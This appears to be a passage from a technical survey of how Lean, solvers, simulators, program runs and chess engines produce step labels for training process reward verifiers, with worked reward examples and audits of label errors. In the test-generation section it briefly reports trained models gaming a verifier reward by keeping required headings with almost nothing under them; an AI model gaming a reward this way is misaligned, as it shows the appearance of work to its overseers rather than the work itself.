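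With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, this method found the exact first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. Because the method outputs the number of the first faulty step, it could also produce training labels under the first-error convention, though it would need many model calls per proof.

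### Writing each sentence with its Lean line

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues start from theorems already in Lean, mostly from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. For each theorem, a model writes a proof as numbered steps, pairing each sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean line that carries it out. This avoids translating finished proofs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier subset.

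A short proof from the corpus that 2*t* ≤ 1 + *t*² for every real number *t* shows the format. The sentences are paraphrased, and the middle column gives only the main part of each Lean line.

| Sentence | Lean | What Lean does |
|---|---|---|
| A square is never negative, so (*t* − 1)² ≥ 0. | `sq_nonneg (t - 1)` | Applies a library theorem about squares |
| Expanding gives (*t* − 1)² = *t*² − 2*t* + 1. | `ring` | Checks an algebraic identity |
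| So *t*² − 2*t* + 1 ≥ 0. | `rw [h2] at h1` | Substitutes one result into another |
| Rearranging gives 2*t* ≤ 1 + *t*². | `linarith [h1]` | Finishes by linear arithmetic |

Lean accepts all four lines, so all four sentences get the label "correct". The instructions require each sentence to describe exactly what its Lean line does, and the sentences together to read as a complete proof that a student could have written. They also forbid the model from hiding the main argument in a single automated command, which might prove the theorem while leaving several prose claims unchecked.

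The model that writes the proofs sees only the theorem and gets no feedback from Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues withhold this feedback because a model that saw Lean's error messages would repair its mistakes or give up, and they need the mistakes as negative examples. They also never ask the model for a wrong proof. Many of the theorems are hard enough that attempts at a correct proof often fail, and these failures should resemble the errors a verifier will meet in practice more closely than deliberate errors would.

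### Deciding what a failure means

Lean then compiles the finished proof. Because each sentence has its own Lean line, the first compilation error can be traced to one sentence, but that sentence may still be correct. In one attempt to prove that if *d* divides *n*, then 2^*d* − 1 divides 2^*n* − 1, the third step correctly used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*^*m* − *y*^*m*, but its Lean line cited the library theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept.

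A second model call therefore reads the theorem, the steps and Lean's output, and returns one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | What happens to the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Lean accepts the proof and the prose matches the Lean code | Every step gets the label "correct" |
| Mathematical error | The argument is false, unjustified or incomplete at the first failing step | That step and all later ones get the label "incorrect" |
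| Syntax error | The mathematics is sound but the code is faulty | The model may patch the code once, and the proof stays only if it then compiles |
| Discard | The theorem is ill-posed, the output is malformed, or the prose and the code describe different mathematics | The proof is dropped |

In the patch, the model may correct punctuation, a renamed identifier or a missing type annotation, but it may not add a fact, change the strategy, reorder the steps or edit the prose. Without these limits, a capable model could repair the mathematics too, and a faulty sentence would be paired with a correct Lean line.

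A proof that stops too early counts as a mathematical error, and its last step gets the label "incorrect". In one case, the last sentence only introduces the letter *S* for a sum, which is not wrong in itself. The label means that the proof fails at this point, so a verifier trained on such labels has to judge whether the argument is complete as well as whether each sentence is true.

### From 17,800 theorems to 10,634 proofs

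The process started with about 17,800 theorems, and 13,940 of them had a labelled proof after the second model call. Removing duplicates, empty proofs and proofs with unsuitable wording left 13,007.

A verifier could learn to spot telltale phrases instead of errors, so filters check the wording of the proofs. One makes the model rewrite any proof whose prose mentions Lean, tactics, a compiler or particular commands. Another removes a faulty proof if the failing sentence contains words that reveal the mistake, such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". This second filter removed 55.2% of the faulty proofs from an earlier "joint" version of the procedure but only 2.3% from the blind version, which is a strong argument for keeping the writer blind.

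A filter based on a list of phrases can't catch every admission of error in a proof. One faulty proof in the corpus requires a number larger than an arbitrary bound, but uses 1. The failing sentence contains an admission that the claim need not hold and is "the weak point of this attempted construction". None of the filter's quoted phrases appears in that sentence, but a verifier could easily learn to respond to such admissions.

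The last cut removes proofs by type of error, reducing the set from 13,007 to 10,634. The second model call assigns each failure to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical faults, such as an unjustified assumption, a missing case or an invalid bound in an inequality. The other four are problems with the formal code, such as applying a library theorem where its conditions don't hold, or relying on an automated command that can't complete the step. After an audit suggested that most steps in these four classes were sound, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure belonged to one of them.

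The final corpus contains 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 step labels, or about 14 per proof. About 94% of the proofs from one main source, Lean-Workbook, are correct, compared with 25% from the other, NuminaMath, because the NuminaMath theorems were chosen to be hard. A verifier could use this difference to guess whether a proof is correct by recognizing its source from the type of problem. To counter this, the training data repeat the rarer kind of proof within each source until correct and incorrect proofs are equally common.

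### The training reward

The LeanPRM verifier reads the theorem and every sentence of the proof, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train it with group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to the same proof, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

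The score for a response is

*r* = 0.7 · *R*_step + 0.3 · [verdict right],

where the bracket is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a proof that contains an error, *R*_step = *R*_c × *R*_i. Here *R*_c is the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and *R*_i is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Either share counts as 1 if the proof has no steps of that kind. For a sound proof, *R*_step is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

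In a six-step proof from the corpus, step 5 asserts without justification that conjugating *x* by *y* leaves *x* unchanged. Steps 1 to 4 are therefore correct, and steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. Suppose the verifier marks only step 6 as incorrect. It has labelled all four correct steps correctly, so *R*_c = 1, but has caught only one of the two incorrect steps, so *R*_i = 1/2. Its overall verdict, "incorrect", is right. The reward is

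*r* = 0.7 × (1 × 1/2) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

Other responses to the same proof would score as follows.

| Steps marked incorrect | *R*_c | *R*_i | Verdict | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | right | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | right | 0.825 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/2 | right | 0.65 |
| all six | 0 | 1 | right | 0.30 |
| none | 1 | 0 | wrong | 0 |

The last two rows show why *R*_step is a product rather than an average. On a proof with both correct and incorrect steps, a model that marks every step the same way earns no step reward. An average would give it half the step reward even if it never read the proof.

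A response also scores 0 if its format is wrong or if its verdict contradicts its own step labels. On a sound proof, the verifier therefore earns either the full reward or nothing, because marking even one step as wrong forces it to call the proof incorrect. But on a faulty proof, a verifier that notices the error and places it one step too early or too late usually keeps part of the reward.

### Where a language model's judgement comes back in

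Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe their labels as grounded in Lean, which determines whether each formal proof compiles and where it first fails. But a language model makes the other decisions: whether a sentence and its Lean line express the same mathematics, whether a failure lies in the argument or in the code, and which class an error belongs to. Error classification alone removed 2,373 proofs, more than a third of those labelled incorrect at that stage.

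The label "incorrect" has weaker support than the label "correct". A proof can't have all its steps labelled "correct" unless Lean accepts the formal version, so if that labelling is wrong, the Lean code usually doesn't match the prose. When a line of Lean fails, it identifies the sentence in question, but only the model judges whether the cause is a mathematical mistake or badly written code. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and in their audit another model disputed far more of the "incorrect" labels than of the "correct" ones.

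FoVer avoids this problem by training on formal text. When the training text is prose, it has to be compared with the formal version. JURY-RL uses a consistency checker for this and FaithSieve uses a faithfulness score, both of which rely on language models. Writing each sentence together with its Lean line makes the comparison easier, because both are written to describe the same step, but Lean can't do the comparison.

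## How do simulators, game engines and program runs produce labels?

A simulator can label a reasoning step that states an action and the resulting situation, such as "pour the large jug into the small one, which leaves 2 litres". Labelling such a step requires no formal proof and, if the step follows a fixed format, no language model to interpret it.

### Running a step

Consider the puzzle of measuring out 4 litres with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. Write (*a*, *b*) for *a* litres in the 3-litre jug and *b* litres in the 5-litre jug, so the puzzle starts at (0, 0). To label a step, a program

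1. reads the action and the claimed state from the text,
2. checks that the rules allow the action,
3. computes the state that the action produces, and
4. compares this state with the claimed one.

Suppose a model fills the 5-litre jug, which gives (0, 5), then pours it into the 3-litre jug and claims (3, 1). The 3-litre jug fills and 2 litres remain in the other, so the true state is (3, 2) and the step gets the label "incorrect".

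In the next step, the model empties the small jug. The step's label depends on the state the simulation starts from. The table shows the labels for two possible claims about the result.

| Claimed result | Simulated from the claimed state (3, 1) | Simulated from the true state (3, 2) | First-error convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| (0, 2) | incorrect | correct | incorrect |

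Simulating from the claimed state gives the step-independent label that FoVer uses. Simulating from the true state tests whether the model's amounts are now right, even if it corrected an earlier mistake without saying so. The first-error convention requires only the position of the first mismatch. Gadetsky and colleagues define the training label of a supervised PRM this way, as a position from 1 to *T* in a solution of *T* steps, or *T* + 1 if there is no error.

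Errors can also arise when a program reads the model's action. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems in ordinary language, requires models to write actions in a fixed format. If an action doesn't match the format, the program replaces it with the permitted action whose spelling is closest. A garbled "pour the 3 into the 5" could become "pour the 5 into the 3", and the simulator would evaluate an action that the model never proposed.

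### Legal moves, reachable goals and good moves

The rules determine whether a move is legal and whether the step states the move's result correctly. These labels are exact as long as the program parses the step correctly and the simulator implements the rules correctly.

A program usually has to search through later states to find out whether the goal can still be reached. The jug puzzle has only 16 states reachable from the start, and none is a dead end, because one can always empty both jugs. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which boxes can be pushed but not pulled, a box in the wrong corner can make the goal unreachable. A simple rule detects this without a search, because a box in a corner can never be pushed out. Where no such rule applies, one successful continuation proves that the goal is reachable, but a program has to check every continuation to prove that it is unreachable. If the search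 stops early without finding a solution, the label "unreachable" is a guess.

Judging how good a move is takes still more search. In the jug puzzle, a complete search shows that the shortest solution takes six moves if you fill the 5-litre jug first and eight if you fill the 3-litre jug first. Chess has too many positions for a complete search. An engine such as Stockfish searches to a limited depth and estimates the value of the positions where it stops, so its evaluation of a move can change when it searches deeper.

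Planning researchers describe such puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists each action's preconditions and effects. VAL, a plan validator, checks a plan against this description and reports any unmet precondition or missed goal. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any plan that passes VAL, so it needs no reference solution. If a task asks for an optimal plan, VAL is not enough, and the planner Fast Downward must first find the optimal cost.

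### Verifiers trained on planning steps

In *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*, Arora and Kambhampati (2023) trained an early planning verifier. They used the language model GPT-2 to judge whether an action was legal in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. They labeled the data without a validator, taking positive examples from a program that made random legal moves. For negative examples, they paired a state with a random action from the dataset and assumed that the action was illegal there. They acknowledge that a few of these actions would be legal. A simulator could have prevented these labeling errors by checking every pair.

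The verifier still improved the plans, which a second GPT-2 model wrote with up to 25 attempts at each of 200 problems. That model reached the goal on 37.5% of the problems on its own and on 65.5% when the verifier screened its moves. The share of problems with an illegal move in the proposed plan fell from 52.5% to 5%.

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, describe a much larger dataset of 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 PDDL domains. At each state, their program samples several random actions, including illegal ones, and labels each action with one of five scores. It then makes the optimal move and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Templates turn the actions into English sentences.

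| Result of the action | Score |
|---|---|
| The action is illegal | 0 |
| The goal becomes unreachable | 0.25 |
| The best remaining plan has to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| The action is legal but belongs to no optimal plan | 0.75 |
| The action belongs to an optimal plan | 1 |

Fast Downward, configured to guarantee optimal plans, supplies the information for these labels. This is feasible because the problems are small, with optimal plans averaging about eight moves. The categories have exact definitions, but the scores assigned to them are a design choice. A move into a dead end ruins a plan as surely as an illegal move does, yet it receives a quarter of the maximum score. The scale also mixes correctness with usefulness, since a label for legality alone would mark four of the five categories "correct".

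Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs on existing mathematical step labels, with and without a similar amount of planning data. They scored the PRMs by F1, the harmonic mean of their accuracy at finding the first error in faulty solutions and their accuracy at approving sound ones. For a Qwen 7B model trained on PRM800K, adding the planning data raised F1 on new planning problems from 54.6 to 90.8. On Rooms, a domain they kept out of training, F1 rose from 25.7 to 80.7.

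The benefit for mathematics was less even. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in mathematical solutions, the same model rose from 60.6 to 62.9, while one trained on Math-Shepherd's roll-out labels rose from 30.4 to 44.0. A strong existing PRM rose only from 73.5 to 73.6. Pisano and Navigli report an average improvement of 13.4%, but this is the mean of four models' relative gains, and most of it comes from the Math-Shepherd model's 45%. The combined training sets were also about twice as large, and no comparison model received the same amount of extra data from another source. Planning data alone gave an F1 of only 18.4 on ProcessBench, so it works there as a supplement, not a replacement.

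### A verifier trained on program runs

For computer code, the simulator can be the program itself. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, trained a PRM for the task of writing a test that exposes a bug. A test consists of an input *x* and an expected output *y*, and it succeeds if

*C*_ref(*x*) = *y* and *C*_buggy(*x*) ≠ *C*_ref(*x*),

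where *C*_buggy is the faulty program and *C*_ref is a correct one. Suppose the faulty program should return the largest number in a list but never returns anything below 0. The input (3, 7) exposes nothing, because both programs return 7. For (−4, −2), the correct program returns −2 and the faulty one returns 0, so this input with the expected output −2 is a successful test.

Running both programs settles whether a finished test works. But the model's solution has three steps (bug analysis, test design and output prediction), and no program run can directly show that a bug analysis is sound. Gan and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo roll-outs. They sample eight continuations from each step, run the resulting tests, and compare the success rate *q* with the rate before the step:

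label = "correct" if *q*_after / *q*_before ≥ 0.9.

If six of eight continuations succeeded before the step and five succeed after it, the ratio is 0.83 and the label is "incorrect". With eight continuations, any drop falls below the threshold, although losing one success could easily be chance. For the first step, or when no earlier continuation succeeded, at least half of the new ones must succeed.

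To filter out noise, Gan and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge the same steps and kept only solutions on which the two methods agreed at every step. This left 23,100 of the 55,200 solutions, with 69,400 step labels. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on these labels.

For evaluation, reviewers checked the automatic labels on 450 steps from 150 separate examples and corrected 46 of them, or 10.2%. After these corrections, the PRM agreed with the labels on 77.1% of the 450 steps. Its precision of 80.8% and recall of 78.6% imply that 257 steps were sound, and that the PRM rejected 55 of these and approved 48 of the 193 faulty ones. A verifier that always answered "correct" would therefore have scored 57%. The reviewers started from the automatic labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with those labels, so the real error rate could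 be higher than 10.2%.

A verifier with this many errors can hurt reinforcement learning, depending on how its score is used. When Gan and colleagues added the score to the reward for every attempt, the model succeeded on 23.3% of test-writing tasks, compared with 25.2% under standard training without the verifier. Some of the model's responses kept the required headings but had almost nothing under them. Adding the score only for tests that the program runs had confirmed raised success to 27.7%.

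### Verifiers for circuits and hardware code

Engineers check circuit designs with SPICE, a simulator that computes voltages and currents. In *ARCS*, Pathak (2026) trained a small reward model on about 41,000 simulated circuits. The model takes a list of components and their values and predicts a score of up to 8. The score depends on whether the simulation runs and how well the circuit meets its specification. This is an outcome reward model that judges designs rather than reasoning in prose.

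Pathak reports that the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.988 with the simulator's scores, and that 93.4% were within half a point. These figures are for 41,000 circuits, apparently the same ones used for training. The model did much less well at best-of-K. The table compares it with choosing the design the generator was most confident in, for a generator trained on examples and one trained further with reinforcement learning.

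| Designs to choose from | Change in score, first generator | Change in score, second generator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.0% | +2.1% |
| 5 | −6.5% | +0.7% |
| 10 | +2.7% | −2.5% |
| 20 | −7.2% | +2.5% |

With 80 trials per comparison, some of this variation may be noise. Best-of-K is also harder than scoring a varied collection of circuits, because the model must rank similar designs for the same specification. On a varied collection, it can achieve a high correlation by separating good circuits from bad ones.

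*VERIRL* (2025) trains a reward model for Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. It samples several programs for each task, simulates them, and pairs programs with different pass rates. The reward model learns to give a higher score to the program that passes more tests. The labels are only relative, since the better program in a pair may still be wrong.

*PhyGround* (2026) trains a model to judge whether generated videos look physically plausible, but its labels are human ratings from 1 to 5, not simulator outputs. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) turns simulated scenes into questions with known answers and trains a language model to answer them, but it doesn't train a verifier. It also notes that a simulator's modelling assumptions may not hold in the real world.

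### Verdicts used directly as rewards

Several planning studies also use the checker's verdict directly as the reward, without a verifier model. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) runs VAL on each plan and gives 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for a valid plan that misses it, −0.1 for an unmet precondition and 0 for a plan that VAL can't read. This oddly rewards an unreadable plan more than a readable one with an unmet precondition. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small models to plan tasks for robots, gives unreadable plans the lowest reward, −1. Unmet preconditions, safety violations and missed goals each have their own range of negative rewards, and a planner's estimate of the remaining distance to the goal ranks the failures within each range.

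The most detailed example comes from chess. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their method verifiable process supervision. They first fine-tune a language model on 10,000 synthetic analyses with fixed wording, so that a simple program can find each claim. They then train it with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding seven types of claim.

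| Claim | Compared with | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Rules of chess | All or nothing, for the right piece and square |
| Check | Rules of chess | All or nothing |
| Forced checkmate | Stockfish | Partial credit if the number of moves is nearly right |
| Win rate | Stockfish | Full within 0.1 percentage points, none beyond 10 |
| Advantage in pawns | Stockfish | Full within 0.1 pawns, none beyond 3 |
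| Best continuation | Stockfish | More for matching the earlier moves |
| Choice of move | The model's own analysis | The chosen move must have the highest claimed win rate |

Credit for a number falls linearly between the two limits. If the model claims a win rate of 84% and Stockfish gives 87%, the credit is 1 − (3 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.71. The last row of the table tests only consistency, so a model can earn that row's credit even if all its win rates are wrong.

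The weights of the seven types change during training. If μₖ is the model's recent average score on type *k*, the weight is

*w*ₖ ∝ exp((1 − μₖ)/*T*),

with a minimum so that no type drops out. The constant *T* controls how strongly the weights favour the types on which the model does worst. Each type starts at 1/7, or about 0.14. In one run, the model soon mastered checks and their weight fell to 0.05, while the weight for continuations, the hardest type, rose to 0.24.

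Kim and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning alone and with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the chosen move.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win rate | Choice fits own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
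| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move improved the models' play but made their explanations worse. Also rewarding the claims repaired the explanations and barely affected the quality of play. The win-rate errors partly reflect omissions, because the evaluation counts a missing estimate as a 100-point error. Even claims that depend only on the rules remained difficult. Qwen3-8B described captures correctly 61.5% of the time after the full training, up from 39.9% after fine-tuning.

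A much smaller model showed a similar pattern on GSM8K. Adding rewards for intermediate arithmetic raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%, while final-answer accuracy stayed at about 76%.

Kim and colleagues use a trained neural network to reward the chosen move, although they present their method as needing no learned reward model. The network has 270 million parameters and was trained to predict the chance of winning after a move. It scores moves rather than prose, but its estimates can still be wrong. Their description does fit the rewards for the seven types of claim, which come from rules, stored Stockfish results and simple comparisons.

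## Which labelling errors do checkers avoid, and which do they introduce?

Checkers avoid errors caused by an annotator's opinion, random sampling or a language model's bias toward certain writing styles. They introduce other errors, mostly because the formal text they check can differ from the original argument. A proof assistant's "incorrect" labels are much less reliable than its "correct" ones.

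### Errors that checkers avoid

Human annotators tire and disagree about what counts as a mistake. Kamoi and colleagues note that the builders of ProcessBench discarded 30% of their annotated solutions because annotators agreed too little. A checker applies the same rules to every step in a dataset.

Monte Carlo roll-outs have two problems, and only one of them is noise. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, work out how large the noise is. If a continuation from a given step reaches the right answer with probability *V*, the success rate over *N* continuations is correct on average and has variance

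*V*(1 − *V*)/*N*.

For *V* = 0.5 and the usual eight continuations, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.18 and is off by at least 0.25 about 29% of the time. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many continuations. Sun and colleagues instead combine each step's estimate with the next step's, which in their simulation makes eight continuations about as precise as ten. On MATH problems, verifiers trained on the resulting labels picked a correct solution from 32 candidates 2.2 percentage points more often.

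Even a perfect estimate of *V* would not show whether the step is correct. A sound step in a hard problem and a faulty step that the model occasionally recovers from can both have *V* = 0.1. If one success in eight continuations is enough for the label "correct", each step gets that label with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. With enough continuations, both get it almost every time. Sun and colleagues attribute the error in roll-out labels to variance and not to bias, which is right if the labels are meant to estimate the success rate, but not if they are meant to show whether the step is correct.

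Roll-outs also depend on a program that compares final answers, which can reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

A language model that judges steps has different faults. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SymDiag* that such judges may prefer fluent reasoning with flawed logic. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model judging answers to MATH problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based answer checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Because the judges' errors overlap, adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. In another study from the survey, the votes of nine leading models together carried about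 as much information as two independent votes.

Writing style doesn't affect the verdicts of Z3 or Lean, because neither processes the prose. LeanPRM's labels are only partly protected from style effects, because a language model reads the prose to interpret each Lean failure.

### A failed proof is not a refutation

A line of Lean can fail whether its claim is true or false. For example, Lean's command for linear arithmetic can't prove *x*² ≥ 0, because *x*² is not linear. It also can't prove *x*² ≥ 1, which is false for *x* = 0. Both lines fail, so a program that records only success or failure labels both claims "incorrect".

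A solver can tell these two claims apart. It reports that no *x* satisfies *x*² < 0, which proves the first claim. For *x*² < 1, it can return *x* = 0, a counterexample (or countermodel) that refutes the second. The logic half of FoVer therefore has good evidence for both labels.

Tests and simulations have the opposite weakness from proof assistants. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still fail in other cases. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%.

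| Checker | What acceptance shows | What rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The encoded step follows | The encoded step fails in a specific case |
| Proof assistant | The formal statement is true | This proof did not work |
| Tests or simulation | No failure in the cases run | A failure in at least one case |

Time-outs complicate the table because the checker stops without reaching a verdict. Z3 can return "unknown", and Lean stops a command that exceeds its computation limit and reports an error. A command that checks a claim case by case might succeed for numbers up to 100 and time out for numbers up to a million, although the reasoning is the same. It is safest to discard such steps, since a time-out isn't evidence that a step is true or false.

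*MathlibLemma* (2026), which has language models propose new lemmas for Lean's library, shows that statements models fail to prove are often true. Expert formalisers tried to prove a sample of these unproved lemmas from scratch and succeeded with many. Others were unprovable as written, often because the model that proposed them had left out a boundary condition that mathematicians take for granted.

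A countermodel refutes the encoded step, but the encoding may be wrong. SymDiag therefore makes two independent translations of each solution step into the logic-programming language Prolog. If the two versions disagree, or if a failure disappears when the system rewrites the encoding in a way the text allows, Cui and colleagues classify the problem as a translation error rather than a reasoning error.

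### The audit of LeanPRM's labels

To measure the gap between the two kinds of label in their own data, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sampled 100 proofs before removing any error classes. They gave these to Claude Opus 5 with the labels hidden and asked it to name the first incorrect step, if there was one. It gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled "correct". Of the 47 labelled "incorrect", it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

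These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of disputed labels is about 30% to 57% for proofs labelled "incorrect" and below 1% to about 10% for proofs labelled "correct". The intervals are far apart, so this judge clearly disputes "incorrect" labels more often than "correct" ones.

In a second audit, the judge read 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes and decided whether each step was correct and justified. A flagged step is the first one in a proof that the procedure had labelled incorrect.

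| Class of first error | Judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Misapplied library theorem | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other formal problem | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Misused automation | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The judge found 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound in the four classes that concern the formal code, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed those classes from the corpus. They kept the last two classes, the largest remaining, even though the judge found 43% of the flagged steps in them sound. They believe most of these are correct steps whose Lean line failed for formal reasons and which the second model call misclassified.

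The two classes make up about half of the incorrect proofs in the finished corpus. If the audit's 43% holds for both, the first flagged step is sound in about 22% of all the incorrect proofs, or more than 900, even if the four mathematical classes that the audit did not cover contain no such mistakes. Under the first-error convention, each mistake also causes later sound steps to be mislabelled. If a 14-step proof is sound throughout and Lean wrongly fails step 5, all ten steps from 5 through 14 get the wrong label.

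These findings all depend on a single judge model, which could be wrong in either direction. It may have missed real gaps, especially since Claude models also wrote the proofs and may share its blind spots. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one judge and that some borderline steps may still be mislabelled.

One proof in their benchmark suggests how a label can end up on the wrong step. The theorem is that any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26 include four whose product is a fourth power. Nine primes are below 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 is the claim that while more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so their product is a square. Removing such pairs one at a time gives at least (*n* − 512)/2 pairs from *n* numbers.

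The benchmark labels this step an unjustified assumption, but the induction is standard and appears valid as written. The Lean line makes a stronger claim, because it counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. Two pairs can have the same root, since 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 36. The prose does not count roots until step 6, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol place the first error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues present the proof as one that a longer-trained version of their verifier labels exactly and the commercial models get wrong. But the label could equally be one step too early, with the verifier reproducing the mistake.

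### When the formal statement is wrong

A mistake in a theorem's formal statement affects every proof of it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives many examples from collections of formal problems. One problem asks for a proof that the segments joining every pair of 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false and no proof of it can pass. Anyone who checked a correct solution against it would label the solution "incorrect".

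In both Lean and Isabelle, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2010 − 2022 = 0. In the FoVer record about Jorge and Simon, the bracket (2010 − 2022 + 2005) is 1993 by ordinary arithmetic, but Isabelle computes 0 + 2005 = 2005. A step that replaced the bracket with 1993 would therefore be labelled "incorrect", and one that replaced it with 2005 would be labelled "correct".

Subtraction can also turn a true theorem into a false one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a problem about numbers of the forms *a*² + 1 and *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. Every number of the first form also has the second, since *b* = *a* + 2 gives the same value. But in Lean's natural numbers, where a negative difference becomes 0, *b* = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5. The number 2, which is 1² + 1, then no longer has the second form, and the theorem fails.

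**Contradictory assumptions.** If a theorem's assumptions can't all be true, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof. Another problem in the same paper describes a sequence where, for every positive *n*, the sum of *a*_*d* over all divisors *d* of *n* is 2^*n*. The Lean version also requires this for *n* = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence meets this condition, so the theorem is provable whatever its conclusion.

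Such contradictions can be hard to notice. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formalisation of a result about the zeros of certain special functions. A model translated the formal statement back into ordinary language, and the translation was judged faithful to the original, but a later review of the proof found contradictory assumptions. The project now replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

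Mechanical tests of this kind are usually right when they flag a statement, but they miss most unfaithful statements. *ProofPatch* (2026) searched a set of labelled Lean statements for counterexamples and contradictions. It flagged 47 statements, only two of them wrongly. But tests that used the Lean statement alone caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original text, so they could be detected only by comparing them with that text.

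### An audit of formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, covering 10,318 problems, and got 4,833 findings. Gupta and Joshi cite this figure in their survey as evidence that formal proofs are not immune to checker errors.

Most of the findings are warnings about operations that could go wrong, such as a division without a condition that the divisor is not zero. The versions also overlap, and one problem can trigger several checks, so the figure does not mean that almost half the problems are defective. Only 398 findings come with a mechanical certificate that something is wrong. Half of these, 199, concern axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can cite it instead of proving anything. Another 79 concern statements that have a counterexample.

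The defects can make provers' success rates too low or too high. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems, one prover solved three of them and another solved two, where neither had solved any before. Repairing statements in the ProofNet benchmark that were weaker than the original problems lowered the provers' success rates. In training data, unprovable statements would cause false alarms, and weakened ones would cause missed errors.

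Language models are not yet dependable at finding these defects. On 92 problems with known answers, each checked for six kinds of error, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It was particularly bad at noticing when a Lean statement misrepresented the original, as opposed to leaving something out.

The audit did not cover the two collections that supply 98% of LeanPRM's theorems, so its rates can't be applied to them directly. LeanPRM's second model call can also discard an ill-posed theorem if the model detects the problem.

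### What happens with students' proofs

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates undergraduates' linear algebra proofs into Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language. The system doesn't produce training data, but it faces the same task as a labelling system that starts from finished text. Errors are rarely counted by people who know the mathematics, but here two researchers who knew the course reviewed 137 proofs by 23 students, containing 1,038 correct steps and 117 incorrect ones, and the instructor settled disagreements.

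| Error | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step translated unfaithfully | 18 of 1,038 | 2% |
| Incorrect step translated unfaithfully | 22 of 117 | 19% |
| Correct step, faithfully translated, but rejected | 40 of 1,020 | 4% |
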